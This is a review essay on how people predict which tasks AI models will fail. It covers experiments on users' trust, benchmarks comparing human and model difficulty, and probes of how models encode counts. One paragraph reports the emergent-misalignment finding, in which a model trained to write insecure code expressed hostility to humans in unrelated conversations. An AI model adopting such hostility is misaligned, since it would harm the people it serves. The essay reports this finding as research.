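### Learning from sixty problems

Dreyfuss and Raux also tested whether projection persists with experience. 117 participants assigned each of 60 problems to a person or an AI, and learned after each one whether it was solved correctly. People solved 78 percent of the grade-school problems and 23 percent of the high-school ones, while the AI solved 66 percent of both. Participants then chose who would do ten more problems of each type. The best choice was people for grade school and the AI for high school. In theory, someone who projects completely never settles on this split, because they would infer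 from the AI's better results on hard problems that it has more ability, and so expect it to do better on easy ones too.

Half the participants dealt with "Morgan", an AI with a human-like logo and answers that appeared as if someone were typing them. The other half dealt with a "black box". The Morgan group was more likely to give the AI all the problems (34 percent versus 15 percent, p = 0.016) and less likely to choose the best split (55 percent versus 73 percent, p = 0.046). The black-box description also lowered general expectations of the AI, but after the researchers controlled for that, the difference in giving the AI all the problems was still about 20 points. An earlier, larger sample showed the same drop in giving the AI all the problems but no increase in choosing the best split. Participants in that sample often misjudged which set of problems was harder for people, so the researchers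 labelled the sets by school level in the later sample.

More than half of the Morgan group still found the best split. People can evidently learn a pattern of errors unlike their own when the tasks come in labelled groups and they get immediate feedback. Given these success rates, the mistake of handing everything to the AI would also lower the expected score only slightly, from 14.4 correct answers out of 20 with the best split to 13.2.

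### A chatbot for parents

The field experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux used Dewey, a chatbot on the website ParentData.org that matches parents' questions to answers that people have vetted. When Dewey matches a question incorrectly, the parent gets a good answer to a different question. For example, a parent who asks which car seat to buy might get an explanation of where in the car to install the seat, or a recommendation for a brand of baby food. Both answers are useless, but a person could more easily make the first mistake.

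The researchers collected five pairs of real conversations like this. Parents had rated the two answers in each pair as equally useless, but one as a much more reasonable misunderstanding than the other. Another 905 people, who were parents or expecting or trying to have a child, then saw three useful answers followed by two useless ones, either both reasonable or both unreasonable. Unreasonable errors reduced participants' estimates of Dewey's accuracy by 80 percent more than reasonable ones, and their trust by 75 percent more. Participants could then choose a link to Dewey or to a list of parenting articles. Dewey was chosen by 39 percent of those who had seen unreasonable errors and 49 percent of those who had seen reasonable ones (p = 0.005). Over the next three weeks, 1.3 percent of the first group (roughly 6 people) and 3.3 percent of the second (roughly 15) used it.

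This experiment varied how humanlike an error looked. It supports the broader idea that people judge AI mistakes by human standards, but because it didn't vary question difficulty, it doesn't directly test whether people expect AI to struggle with the questions humans find hard.

### What one answer implies about another

It is natural to assume a single level of ability within school mathematics. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how far people extend their conclusions about a model from one subject to another. They define the human generalization function, b(x | x′, f), as a person's belief that model f will answer question x correctly after seeing how it answered question x′.

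Participants estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer one question correctly, saw a model's response to another question, and could then revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard benchmarks, covering subjects from law to logic puzzles. In a pilot with random pairs of questions, people usually didn't change their estimate. The researchers therefore trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict which pairs would change people's estimates, and showed those pairs more often. They collected 18,972 judgements.

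BERT's predictions reached an AUC of 0.81, meaning that given one pair that changed beliefs and one that didn't, it would rank the first higher about 81 percent of the time. A baseline based only on whether the model's earlier answer was right scored 0.60, so people's generalisations follow regular patterns. BERT predicted a change of belief in 46 percent of cases after a wrong answer and 32 percent after a right one. In one example, a correct answer about basic colours was unlikely to affect beliefs about a complex chemistry question, but a wrong answer was more likely to, which fits the ability model. A correct answer about a television sitcom, however, had no effect on beliefs about arithmetic. Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that people see abilities in some subjects, such as mathematics and physics, as more closely related than others.

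These beliefs affect how well a model works in practice, because people choose which questions to give it. Vafa and colleagues imagine two models that can both do all arithmetic. One can do nothing else, while the other can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which is simpler. A user who correctly limits the weaker model to arithmetic gets no wrong answers. A user who decides that the stronger model is good at all mathematics, and gives it equal numbers of the three kinds of question, gets wrong answers to a third of them. The stronger model is more useful if errors are harmless, but it may be worse if they cause serious harm.

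To test real models, the researchers scored each prediction as

y·b + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

where y is 1 if the model is right and 0 if it is wrong, b is the person's belief that it will be right, and α is the weight of a wrong answer relative to a right one. A user with a given α should rely on the model only when b is at least α/(1 + α). BERT's estimates stood in for people's beliefs. These are the scores of three of the eight models at four such thresholds, where higher is better:

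| Model | 50% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |

GPT-4 ranked first of the eight models at the 50 and 90 percent thresholds but last at 99 percent, where the much smaller Alpaca ranked first. At 99 percent, a wrong answer counts 99 times as much as a right one, so the score mostly reflects how much people doubted a model on the questions it got wrong. The scores imply that people's average confidence on those questions was a little over 60 percent for both models, and only about one point higher for GPT-4. This reversal is weak evidence because the comparison uses 500 sampled pairs and the table gives no margins of error, but the argument that a more capable model can do worse when people misjudge its limits doesn't depend on it.

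### Errors on easy and hard diagrams

If people project human difficulty onto AI, errors on easy tasks should reduce their use of an AI tool more than errors on hard tasks. Anthis, Cha and colleagues at Microsoft Research predicted this effect but did not find it in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026).

Their 577 American participants watched a tool attempt ten diagrams, ranging from three boxes in a row to seven boxes with a fork. Depending on the group, it failed on the one, three or five simplest diagrams or on the same number of the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a 50-cent reward for each success. The computer drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid it and wrote a prompt for the tool. Because the bid didn't determine the price, participants had no reason to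 bid more or less than they thought the chance was worth.

More errors lowered the average bid, from 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five. But average bids did not differ significantly between participants who saw errors on easy diagrams (23 cents) and those who saw errors on hard ones (25 cents; p = 0.161).

### Why the results might differ

The diagram experiment could easily have missed an effect as small as the one for ChatGPT's failures. Anthis and colleagues chose their sample size to detect a difference of about 5 cents. For someone who bids the expected value of a 50-cent reward, that is a 10-point difference in the estimated chance of success, twice the extra drop after an easy failure in the mathematics experiment. The bids also responded weakly to errors in general. Raising the error rate from 10 to 50 percent should lower an expected-value bid by 20 cents,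 but bids fell by only 6. At that rate, a 5-point change in belief would move the bid by less than a cent. One possible reason is that participants had to write their own prompts, so their bids may also have reflected confidence in themselves.

A more basic difference is that participants in the mathematics experiment saw one result before revising their prediction, while those in the diagram experiment saw ten. In the diagram experiment, a tool that failed on the easy diagrams also succeeded on the hard ones, so its failures suggested that it was weak and its successes suggested that it was strong. In the invented example above, the probability that the solver is strong is 37.5 percent whether it fails an easy problem and solves a hard one or does the reverse.

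The match is exact because the example follows a common model of test scores, in which p = 1/(1 + e^(δ − θ)). For a fixed set of tasks, the probability of any pattern of results then depends on ability in proportion to

e^(θ × number of successes) / ∏(1 + e^(θ − δᵢ))

Under this model, the estimate of ability depends only on how many tasks the solver got right, not on which ones. For a given number of errors, the two groups saw the same ten tasks and the same number of successes, so someone who projects human difficulty completely should bid the same in both groups. With other curves the effects needn't cancel exactly, but the lack of a difference is still not good evidence against human projection. Anthis and colleagues expected a difference for a different reason. They thought surprising errors would make the tool seem less predictable, so cautious participants would bid less.

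Average bids also can't distinguish projection from its opposite. Participants who learned that the tool failed on easy diagrams might have bid less for those and more for hard ones, with little effect on the average. Comparing bids diagram by diagram would help settle this, and the researchers have published their data.

Anthis and colleagues did find two signs that difficulty matters. Participants' general expectations of AI were significantly worse after errors on easy diagrams than after errors on hard ones (p = 0.036). And in the groups that saw five errors, people who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI bid significantly less if the errors were on easy diagrams. The second finding is exploratory, and its standard errors are surprisingly small for a fraction of one group. If it holds up, experience may weaken projection. That could matter for the mathematics predictions,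 which date from 2023, when fewer people had much experience with chatbots. The researchers suggest that people may accept errors a human wouldn't make as long as they can see clearly where the tool fails, as could the participants who learned to split the mathematics problems correctly.

### Forecasts about what is inside a model

These experiments measured how lay users predict performance. None tested whether a model encodes information it fails to report, or whether it uses the information it encodes. Someone could be good at predicting a model's wrong answers and still be wrong about what causes them.

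There appears to be no controlled study in which researchers or lay users forecast the result of a probe or an intervention on a language model before anyone ran it. The closest case is an informal one about a network that moves a mouse through mazes to find cheese. In 2023 a researcher who posts as TurnTrout, in *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results*, asked readers for probabilities before his team published its findings. Two commenters gave 60 and 70 percent to the claim that linear probes halfway through the network would locate the cheese with more than 70 percent accuracy. They disagreed much more about whether editing up to a tenth of the network's activity could send the mouse to chosen places in most mazes. One gave a 75 percent chance that this was impossible, and the other gave 7 percent. The team later found that changing a single activation often worked,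 reliably for targets in the upper right and less so elsewhere. That favours the second commenter, but there were only a few volunteers, and one had already talked to the team about its results, so the exercise is weak evidence of how well researchers forecast.

Another survey involved language models, but it asked about their behaviour. The post *on emergent misalignment* quotes Owain Evans, whose team had found that training a model to write insecure code made it express hostility to humans in unrelated conversations. Before publishing, the team showed other researchers a long list of possible results that included the real ones. Evans says the researchers found the real results highly surprising, but he gives no figures.

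Some work on model internals does record predictions in advance. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026), a study of sign errors in mathematics, tests six predictions about each model. The researchers fixed the predictions, and a numerical pass mark for each, before looking at the test data, and they report both hits and misses. This protects the study from hindsight, but it tests one team's hypotheses, not people's general ability to guess what a model contains. *Predictive Credit* (2026) lists several projects that test forecasts of research results in AI and neuroscience, but none specifically about probes or interventions in language models.

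## Which tasks people and models find difficult

Human projection is a mistake only if models and people find different things hard. On the school mathematics questions described above, human difficulty explained almost none of the variation in ChatGPT's results. Findings on other tasks range from moderate agreement to a clear reversal, in which models did better on the tasks people found harder. Much of this spread comes from how the researchers chose the tasks.

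AI researchers often speak of a "jagged frontier", meaning that models can do some highly technical tasks but fail at some that look trivial. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) trace the idea to a 2023 working paper on knowledge workers by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, and to remarks by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy in 2024. The term implies only that there are surprising exceptions, so tasks that are harder for people could still usually be harder for models.

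### No question too easy to fail

The best-known early comparison of what people and models find difficult is *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024). The researchers tested 32 models from three families, up to GPT-4, on sums, anagrams, questions about cities, science questions and tasks such as reordering a list. To measure human difficulty, they asked people how likely a person would be to fail. For most of the tasks, they then looked for a simple feature that matched the answers, such as the number of carries in a sum or the number of letters in an anagram. On their difficulty scale of 0 to 100, a three-letter anagram scored 18 and a sixteen-letter one scored 97.

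Accuracy fell as human difficulty rose in almost every case, but the models made mistakes at nearly every level of difficulty. The one exception was GPT-4, which was nearly perfect on the easier science questions. None of Meta's LLaMA models reached 60 percent on even the easiest questions, and GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on medium and hard ones. Zhou and colleagues worried that users who see a model add 50-digit numbers might start to rely on it as a calculator and then get a wrong answer to "Add 3913 and 92".

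In a follow-up document, Zhou and colleagues collected dozens of similar failures by newer models, including OpenAI's o1-preview and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These examples were hand-picked, so they can't show how common such failures were. The original study left out models that reason at length before answering, as today's leading models do.

### Humanity's First Exam

In November 2026, Kelly and colleagues at Google published a test of how reliably current models do simple tasks. They started from social media posts of leading models making elementary errors, and sorted a trial set of 500 prompts into 23 narrow abilities, such as counting objects or following a drawn arrow. They then wrote new prompts, called seeds, for each ability. A seed had to make at least one of five models fail at least once in four attempts. It also had to be easy to explain and solvable without expertise,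 and a leading model's failure on it had to look absurd. In one prompt from the finished test, the model is shown a picture of coffee mugs and has to count those at the front with no steam rising from them.

The researchers wrote four variants of each seed, changing names, order or layout while keeping the logic. They kept a variant only if it also made at least one model fail. This gave them 315 families of five prompts.

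Four people then tried each seed with pen and paper, without calculators, web search or character counters. They answered 80.3 percent correctly, and the typical seed took them a minute and a half. The researchers discarded every family whose seed more than one of the four people had answered incorrectly, and another 115 because of problems such as ambiguous prompts or wrong reference answers. They also cut one variant from each remaining family, which left 136 families of four prompts, or 544 prompts. People had answered 90.8 percent of the remaining seeds correctly, but nobody measured how well people do on the variants.

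Eighteen models attempted every prompt six times. The usual score, pass@1, is the share of single attempts that succeed. Kelly and colleagues also wanted to know how often a model would get all four prompts in a family right four times each, which takes sixteen correct answers. They estimated this as

family score = ∏ C(cⱼ, 4) / C(6, 4)

where cⱼ is the number of correct answers in six attempts at prompt j, C(n, 4) is the number of ways to choose four attempts out of n, and ∏ multiplies the results for the four prompts. Suppose a model makes one mistake in its 24 attempts at a family. Its pass@1 is 96 percent, but its family score is only C(5, 4)/C(6, 4) = 5/15, or 33 percent.

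| Model | One attempt (pass@1) | All sixteen attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

The second column has to be lower because sixteen attempts offer more chances to fail than one. On average, about half of the shortfall comes from prompts a model got wrong all six times, and the other half from prompts it sometimes got right.

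Nearly every model solved nearly every family at least once in sixteen attempts. Kelly and colleagues conclude that leading models rarely fail because they lack the underlying ability. The pass@1 scores support this, but the sixteen-attempt figure adds little, because random guessing among four possible answers would also succeed at least once in sixteen tries 99 percent of the time.

A model that fails one prompt is only slightly more likely than chance to fail the others in the family, but different models tend to fail the same prompt. In one family about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant, which produced 78 of the family's 89 wrong answers. The researchers had checked that all four prompts in the family followed the same logic. Something about that variant is hard for models, and a person who knew only the type of task could not have predicted it.

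About 73 percent of all wrong answers came from misperceiving an image. The models most often misjudged a position, direction or path (31 percent of wrong answers) or miscounted objects (23 percent). An AI judge assigned these causes, and a second one agreed with it in 84 percent of cases. Images appear in 58 percent of the prompts, so many of the errors would involve them anyway, but models were also less consistent on these prompts. The top nine models had family scores of 83 to 97 percent on text alone and 64 to 89 percent with images. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high increased its family score from 55 to 98 percent on mathematical and symbolic tasks, but only from 67 to 70 percent on vision. These results measure performance, so they don't show whether the model fails to encode what is in the picture or encodes it and doesn't use it.

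### A correlation of −0.64

Kelly and colleagues also compared which kinds of task were hard for people and for models. Across 19 subcategories, Spearman's rank correlation (ρ) between human and model accuracy was −0.64, where 1 means the two rankings are identical and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. People did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always got right. Counting objects and reading text in images were among the easiest tasks for people and among the hardest for models.

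This correlation resembles Moravec's paradox but can't be generalised to tasks at large. The earlier table divided tasks into four boxes by whether they are easy or hard for people and for AI. Kelly and colleagues deliberately drew from only one box, because they wanted prompts that people can solve and that some model fails in a way that looks shocking. Narayanan thinks a similar but unintended selection produced the paradox. The correlation describes differences among tasks in that one box, so it can't show how the four boxes relate to each other.

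The filters may even have created the reversal. By the time the researchers wrote the seeds, in May and June 2026, good models rarely failed at plain arithmetic. An author who needed a model to fail would have had to write a fiddly problem, and fiddly problems also trip up people with only pen and paper. On one prompt, which was to list the capital letters in a sentence, three of the four people left out or added a letter. For visual tasks, an ordinary-looking picture may have been enough to make a model fail. The researchers did not test this explanation, but such selection would make people look worse at symbolic tasks and better at visual ones than they would on a fair sample.

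The human and model scores also come from different sets of prompts. The human scores cover all 315 candidate seeds, while the model scores cover only the 136 left after the researchers removed the ones people found hardest. Kelly and colleagues therefore treat only the order of the categories as comparable. They report that the five models they used while writing the seeds show the same order of broad categories across all 315, which makes it less likely that the difference in prompts alone produced the reversal. However, some subcategories are very small, and logical deduction has only two seeds in the final set.

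The reversal is also of little help with individual prompts. Models answered 89 percent of the final seeds correctly when all four people had solved them, and 93 percent when only three had. This small difference is the opposite of what human difficulty would predict, but all the harder seeds had been removed, so human difficulty varied little among those that remained.

### Puzzles where the correlation is positive

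Two studies of word puzzles found that models tend to struggle where people do. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (Tuck and Verma, 2025) used the New York Times Spelling Bee, in which players make as many words as they can from seven letters. Each word must have at least four letters and include a designated one. For each word in 58 daily puzzles, the study compared how many of 10,000 players had found it with how often models missed it.

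Human difficulty correlated weakly with the miss rate, at 0.28 to 0.42 depending on the model. The human ranking therefore accounts for 8 to 18 percent of the variation in the model ranking. The players could use hints that the models didn't get, such as a grid showing how many words of each length began with each letter.

Some of the exceptions look very odd. About 91 percent of players found "data", but the models missed it 94 percent of the time, and they missed "loll" 98 percent of the time. Tuck and Verma suggest that models favour common letter patterns and so miss words with doubled or repeated letters, though they did not test this. The miss rates are less striking than they seem, because most of the systems compared missed most of the words. The rates cover 39 combinations of model and settings, of which 30 used the open Qwen3 models, and even the best of those 30 found only 23 percent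 of the words.

The second study used a Dutch puzzle format with three clues to one word. *Advocaat*, for example, is the answer to clues about a football coach, a drink like eggnog and a lawyer. van Noord and Voors (2026), in *The Shared Word*, collected three human answers to each of 200 puzzles, and 54 percent of those answers were correct. These are the accuracies of four of the models, with the puzzles grouped by how many of the three people solved them:

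| Model | None | One | Two | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 3.5% | 6.4% | 1.9% | 8.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 21.3% | 33.3% | 41.5% | 55.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 31.4% | 50.0% | 68.6% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum reasoning | 72.5% | 90.4% | 93.4% | 95.3% |

For all but the weakest models, accuracy in the table mostly rises with the number of people who solved the puzzle. One likely reason is that common words appear often in both people's reading and models' training data. The answer's frequency in Dutch news text has a correlation of 0.45 with model accuracy and 0.34 with human success. But human difficulty is a limited guide, since GPT-5.6 Sol solved nearly three quarters of the puzzles that none of the three people solved.

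Van Noord and Voors chose their puzzles very differently from Kelly and colleagues. They started with Dutch Wikipedia pages that list several meanings of a word, removed clues that seemed too obscure for people, and did not require any model to fail.

### How one model can produce either sign

Filtering is only part of the explanation. Each word-puzzle study ranked items within a single kind of task, while the figure of −0.64 comes from comparing the averages of 19 kinds. An invented example shows how the same people and the same model can produce both positive and negative correlations.

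| Task | People correct | Model correct |
|---|---|---|
| Count 5 objects in a picture | 99% | 90% |
| Count 10 objects | 97% | 80% |
| Count 20 objects | 95% | 70% |
| Add two 3-digit numbers | 90% | 99% |
| Add two 6-digit numbers | 80% | 97% |
| Add two 12-digit numbers | 70% | 95% |

For n tasks without ties, Spearman's correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a task's two ranks. Among the counting tasks alone, the rankings are identical and ρ is 1. The same is true of the sums. But when all six tasks go into one ranking, every task's two ranks differ by three, so Σd² is 54 and ρ is 1 − 324/210, or −0.54. If a researcher averages each kind of task first, only two points remain and ρ is −1.

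More objects or more digits make a task harder for almost any system, so people and models tend to agree about difficulty within one kind of task. Which kind of task is harder depends on what each system is good at, so people and models may agree or disagree when comparing kinds. This distinction reconciles Zhou and colleagues' results with the newer ones, since Zhou and colleagues measured difficulty separately for each of their five kinds of task.

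Even within one kind of task, the same items may not be difficult for both people and models. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), an analysis of many studies in which AI grades short written answers, found no reliable link between how well human graders agreed on a question and how well models graded it. *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (2025) ranked seven types of tricky sentence by difficulty, and larger models' rankings were mostly closer to the human one. But "garden-path" sentences, which readers tend to misread at first ("The old man the boats"), were harder for models than the other types.

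The format of the task and the choice of models also affect how closely human and model accuracy correlate. In *FriendBench* (2026), people and 26 models judged whether the two speakers in a conversation already knew each other. Across all the models, human and model accuracy correlated strongly when the models were given the audio, moderately with video, and hardly at all with a transcript. When only the strongest model for each format was included, the correlation remained robust only for video.

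Exam questions for students, unlike those in Humanity's Last Exam, were not written to catch out models. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave 21 models over 4,000 questions that real students had already answered, taken from a US medical licensing exam, a Cambridge English reading test and the SAT, a US college admission test. Of the third of medical questions that students found hardest, 70 percent were solved by more than 90 percent of the models. The figure for the other three sets of questions was between 22 and 32 percent. Questions that students found easy but most models failed were very rare, making up between 0 and 1.3 percent of the easiest third in each set. Models clearly do fail some easy questions, but this material suits them because it is text and some of it may have been in their training data.

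### Whether models can judge difficulty

If human difficulty is an unreliable guide, a model's own judgement might be a better one. Li and colleagues first showed each model questions with their correct answers and asked how difficult students would find them. The models' estimates had an average correlation of 0.28 with real student results, ranging from 0.13 for the medical questions to 0.41 for SAT mathematics. Stronger models were not reliably better. GPT-4.1 had the highest average, at 0.44, while the newer GPT-5 averaged 0.34.

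The models' ratings bunched together at the easy end of the scale. Other researchers have seen the same tendency. In *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026), GPT-5.4 underestimated the difficulty of questions from a reading and writing test, and the older GPT-4.1 did best. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) cites a Brazilian exam of 1,031 questions whose difficulty ten models all underestimated. Asking a model to play a weak student hardly helps. In Li and colleagues' tests, the instruction usually changed the share of questions the model got right by less than one percentage point.

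Li and colleagues also found that the models' ratings agreed more with each other than with the student data, which they call a "machine consensus". Such agreement doesn't always mean that models have moved away from people. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (Nakayashiki and Watanabe, 2026) compared which sentences people and models would highlight in a document. Recent models agreed with readers about as much as two readers agreed with each other, and agreed among themselves more than four times as much. The readers differed so widely about what stands out that no model could agree closely with all of them. This can't explain the exam results, because each medical question's difficulty was an average over more than 300 students, so the models share an error there.

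Alternatively, the ratings may reflect what the models themselves find hard. Li and colleagues tested this by checking whether a model gave higher difficulty ratings to the questions it got wrong. When a question that a model got wrong was compared with one it got right, the former had the higher rating 56 percent of the time on average, compared with 50 percent by chance. GPT-5 did best, with 67 percent. Li and colleagues conclude that models can't predict their own limits, but their test was not well suited to showing this because it asked the models to rate difficulty for students rather than for themselves, and gave them the correct answers.

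In *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) ran a fairer test with 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems and 38 models. Each model rated a problem's difficulty from 1 to 10 without solving it or seeing the answer, and attempted it separately. Accuracy tended to be lower on problems rated harder, but the correlation was only −0.185. Accuracy was about 67 percent in the quarter of cases that models rated easiest, 68 percent in the second quarter, 59 percent in the third, and 38 percent in the quarter rated hardest. So the models could pick out many of the hardest problems but could not rank the rest. The correlation may be weak partly because the analysis pools the models, and one model's 5 may be another's 7.

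Akimitsu also added an irrelevant passage, typically 37 words long, to each problem. It lowered accuracy by 12.3 percentage points, yet the models rated the altered problems 0.18 points easier on average. That change in ratings could be chance (p = 0.071), but there was no sign that the models registered the added difficulty. Accuracy fell by 17.6 percentage points on the problems they had rated easiest and by 6.1 on those they had rated hardest. Part of this gap arises because models had never solved 42 percent of the hardest-rated cases even without the passage, so accuracy on those cases could not fall.

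Li and colleagues go further and say that models lack an internal signal of their own likely errors. Ratings can't establish that, because a model could encode that it is likely to fail without using that information when it rates a problem. Neither study examined the models' internal representations.

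## What models encode when they miscount

The usual explanation of letter-counting errors is that models receive text as tokens, which don't show individual letters. The strict version predicts that models don't encode the number of r's in "strawberry", so a probe for it will fail. In a milder version, models learn which letters a token contains, as Kaushal and Mahowald's probes showed, and the prediction is only that they don't add the letters up. Under either version, models should have little trouble counting things that are whole tokens.

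### Letters in a word

Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, looked for letter counts inside twelve open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 2 to 9 billion weights each. The models completed sentences such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is", and the researchers took the most probable next token as the answer. They balanced their 10,000 prompts between one, two and three occurrences, so guessing would score 33 percent. Models trained only to predict text scored about that, and those also trained to follow instructions scored around 40 percent. Qwen2.5-3B almost always answered 1. Llama-3.2-3B spread its answers nearly evenly over the three numbers, regardless of the word.

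The researchers then trained separate linear probes for each letter to read its count, and tested them on words left out of training. At single tokens, probes on the early layers of Qwen2.5-3B read the count within the token correctly more than 90 percent of the time. At the last token of a word, where the count has to cover all the word's tokens, accuracy was above 80 percent in most layers of every model. At the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer, accuracy in Qwen2.5-3B fell below 80 percent. The probes could decode the correct count even when the model's answer was wrong.

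If these probes read a true count, both versions of the usual explanation fail for these models. But testing the probes on separate words rules out only memorisation, not shortcuts. A word with three i's is usually longer than a word with one, and may well end in "-ibility". A probe could do fairly well by detecting length and endings, and a probe for y could do well by detecting adverbs. Datta and colleagues did not match words for length, and they used no control tasks with random labels because they thought their split of the words was sufficient. Fitting and scoring the probes on words of equal length would be a stricter test. The averages are also hard to judge, because guessing would score 50 percent for a letter that almost never occurs twice in a word and less for a common one.

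To locate the error, Datta and colleagues applied the logit lens to about 100 wrong answers. At each step, they subtracted the probability of the right answer from that of the wrong one. In Qwen2.5-3B, this gap grew by about 9 percentage points in the last layer's attention part and by 8 in its feed-forward block, which works on each position separately. In Llama-3.2-3B, nearly all of the growth, about 7.5 points, came from the last feed-forward block. They conclude that these late components suppress a correct answer.

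This measure would have shown some late growth in any case, because every example ended in a wrong answer and the gap that this guarantees can only open once the model is close to writing a digit. Patching gave more direct evidence. When the researchers copied the activity of one attention head in Qwen's last layer from a prompt that the model answered correctly into a prompt with a different word or letter, the output moved away from the first prompt's answer. No single head carried the count from the word to the end of the prompt.

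Accuracy also fell as the number of tokens in a word increased. This counts somewhat against the idea that models miscount because letters are hidden inside tokens, since splitting a word into more tokens hides less. But words with more tokens also tend to be longer, which may explain the drop.

### Ten apples

Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, used a task without hidden letters. The prompt contained the word "apple" ten times and asked how often it appeared. Each "apple" was exactly one token. Five small models gave these answers, and they gave the same ones on every run:

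| Model | Ten apples, spaces between | Ten apples, commas between | Ten different words, spaces between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8 | 8 | 10 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 14 | 10 | 11 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Three of the five failed when tokenization hid nothing, so tokenization can't fully explain counting errors. Adding commas corrected two of the three, which few people would expect.

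To test whether the models that miscounted still encoded the count, Venkatesh ran 13 prompts with 3 to 15 apples, recorded the residual stream at the last token, and fitted a linear probe at each layer. The probes were scored by R², the share of the variation in the true counts that their predictions explain. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always predicts the average scores about 0. In Llama-3.2-1B, the probe on the embeddings scored −0.17, but the probe at every layer from the first on scored above 0.99.

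The logit lens then showed where the wrong answer formed. In Llama-3.2-1B, no number ranked first until layer 13 of 16, when 12 did. It still ranked first after the attention part of layer 14, but that layer's feed-forward block changed the top answer to 8. The number 10 stayed among the top five but never overtook 8. In all three failing models, a feed-forward block between 85 and 93 percent of the way through the network produced the final wrong answer, while the probe at that depth still scored at least 0.95. Venkatesh concludes that the block overwrites a correct count.

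Ablation gives this conclusion little support in Llama-3.2-1B. When Venkatesh set the output of the layer 14 block to zero, the model still answered 8 for ten apples. Its answer changed from 8 to 16 for twelve and fifteen apples, and from the correct 8 to 7 for eight apples. It never answered 10. The block affects the output, but removing it did not uncover a correct answer. The logit lens also gave 12 just before the block for every list length tested from 8 to 15. So for ten apples, the block replaced one wrong number with another, at least in the form that the output step reads.

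The case is stronger in Llama-3.2-3B. With ten apples, the leading number was 10 before the block in layer 26 and 14 after it. Venkatesh replaced the block's output with its average over prompts listing different words. The model then answered 8, 9, 11, 11, 13 and 14 for lists of 8, 9, 10, 11, 12 and 15 apples, never off by more than one. Something in this model tracks the length of the list, and the block interferes with it.

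### Count or position

A simpler possible explanation for the probe scores is that the probe reads the last token's position rather than the count. Each additional apple moves the end of the prompt one token further along, so in these 13 prompts the count equals that position minus a constant, and a probe that read only position would score a perfect 1. The low score at the embeddings doesn't distinguish between the two, because in these models an embedding contains neither a count nor a position.

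Venkatesh also fitted probes to lists of different words. In the middle layers of Llama-3.2-1B, these probes were off by 0.29 to 0.52 words, compared with 0.09 to 0.25 for repeated words. Venkatesh takes this to mean that the model encodes the count most precisely where it gets the answer wrong. But prompts that repeat "apple" differ from each other only in length, while lists of different words also differ in content. A probe would therefore more easily read any signal that grows with length, including position, from the repeated-word prompts.

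Prompts in which position, list length and the number of apples vary independently would show which of the three a probe reads. For each possibility, the table below shows what a probe fitted to the original prompts should give on three invented test prompts.

| Test prompt | If it reads position | If it reads list length | If it reads the number of apples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 apples, after 5 extra tokens of instructions | 10 | 5 | 5 |
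| 10 words, of which 6 are apples | 10 | 10 | 6 |
| 5 apples with commas between them (9 tokens) | 9 | 5 | 5 |

Venkatesh's prompts already include mixed lists. The two larger Qwen models, which count ten apples correctly, answered 10 and 8 instead of 9 when a banana replaced one apple in the middle. At some layers, the smaller model gave the banana two to four times as much attention as an apple, but its wrong total shows that it did not subtract the banana. Both models may have been reporting the length of the list. Running the probes on mixed lists would show whether any layer encodes the number of apples rather than the length of the list.

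Even a probe that passed these tests would not show that the model uses the count. The counting tests on six models in the first section showed that a readable count can have almost no effect on the answers. A convincing intervention would change the supposed count from ten to seven, leave position unchanged, and lower the answer by three.

When Venkatesh replaced the ten apples with ten 1s or ten 0s, Llama-3.2-1B answered 10, but with ten 7s it answered 9. The digits took up the same positions as the apples, so the error depends partly on what the model is counting. However, this test used only lists of ten, so the correct answers could reflect a tendency to answer 10.

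### Counting characters in a line

Predicting line breaks is a better-understood case of counting, though people rarely think of it as counting. Much of the text on the internet, including old emails, source code and court rulings, has a fixed line width. To predict where a line breaks in such text, a model needs to know how many characters the line already contains, how wide the lines are, and how long the next word is. A person can see when a line is full, but a model receives only token numbers, which do not indicate how long the tokens are.

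Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text wrapped to a fixed width. They removed the line breaks from ordinary prose and wrapped it again at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, the model predicted the breaks with high probability. In their main example, the lines are 50 characters wide and the last one has reached 42. The next word is "aluminum", which doesn't fit, so the model predicts a line break. In a matching prompt about tin, the word fits and the model writes it.

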